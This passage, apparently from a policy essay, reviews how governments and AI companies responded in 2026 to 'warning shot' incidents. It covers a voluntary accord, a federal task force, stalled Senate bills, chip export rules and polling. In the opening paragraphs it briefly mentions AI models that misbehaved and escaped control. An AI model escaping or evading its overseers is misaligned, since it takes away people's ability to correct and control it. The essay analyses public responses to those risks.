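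These incidents fit the definition of a warning shot, and ARI used that phrase, because the damage was limited and everyone could see it. They are also relevant to Karnofsky's worry that a misaligned AI would leave no evidence, since these models misbehaved early. It isn't clear that California's law would have required either company to report what happened, because the law mostly counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt.

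In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety, PBS reported. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, the head of its alignment science team, who wrote that people there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone.

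Opinion polls suggest the public was already worried. Pew reported in June, before the escapes came to light, that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put the figure at 64 percent in October, with only 8 percent saying it was too slow. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the comparison could miss a small change. But the incidents seem to have increased politicians' attention more than the number of worried voters.

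Trump's position changed several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a committee of directors read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that some of these commitments might later become law. He promised the same day not to limit the technology.

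On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal work on AI so that America stays ahead and the public benefits. It is meant to consult infrastructure operators, which could help them harden their systems, but he announced no new powers for it over developers. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

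Congress produced several bills but no safety law. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried and failed to get the Senate to pass his "AI Emergency Button Act" without a full vote (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Talks between the two parties on a broader bill had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped Senator Mark Warner's safety bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Senate did pass Warner's separate bill on health care cybersecurity and sent it to the House. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier suggestion that measures to protect hospitals face less opposition than measures to restrain AI companies.

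Two more formal steps followed in November, but neither was mainly a reaction to the summer. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced American chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It closes a route by which Chinese laboratories had used chips they couldn't import. If the rule works, it slows one group of followers and so lengthens an American developer's defensive window. But the administration's motive was competition, and China may be less willing to join a common halt with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

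Two days later, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, and The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments haven't decided whether the text will be legally binding. Even if governments agree on a treaty on schedule, it will have taken at least 15 years, and countries would then have to ratify it.

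By early December, the warning shot had led to mostly voluntary measures: an accord, a task force and a company's pause. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could stop an accident from turning into a war. Some of those who reacted may have been waiting for an excuse. Amodei had written months earlier that stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence of concrete danger. After the evidence had improved, he told reporters at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

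### A pessimist's and an optimist's reading

On a pessimistic reading, little changed between the promises that seven companies made in July 2023 and the accord that six signed in September 2026. Four companies signed both. The later promises add outside auditors, but a company still can't be fined for breaking them. Meanwhile, Trump repealed the only requirement that the US had introduced quickly, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, and Anthropic abandoned the strictest promise that any company had made. Hardly any of these measures reached local utilities such as waterworks. The June order tried to help them but gave them no money.

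Optimists compare the present with 2022, when no government had an institute that could test an advanced model, no law required developers to explain how they would prevent a catastrophe, and no leading company had publicly stopped training its best models out of fear of what they might do. California passed SB 53 only two months after Karnofsky's pessimistic remarks about regulation in July 2025. Within a year of that, the American government had taken a leading model off the market and OpenAI had paused its own training.

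Both descriptions are accurate. The optimist is right that people will restrain AI developers once they are frightened enough, which is more than many pessimists expected. But the pessimists have the stronger case on protection. The restraints that came within days or weeks were voluntary or short-lived, while most of the lasting duties took more than two years and mainly require developers to publish information. A developer with an aligned AI would find more officials willing to listen than in 2022, and more who could test its claims, but it still couldn't count on them to pay for protections such as the engineer at the waterworks.

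The politics of AI may keep changing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, November's elections to Congress favoured candidates who back AI regulation, and campaigners have begun suing AI companies over the risk of losing control of their systems. A single senator can block a bill that others try to pass without a vote, as happened in September. If supporters have enough votes in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, they can use the ordinary procedure instead, though Trump could still veto what they pass.
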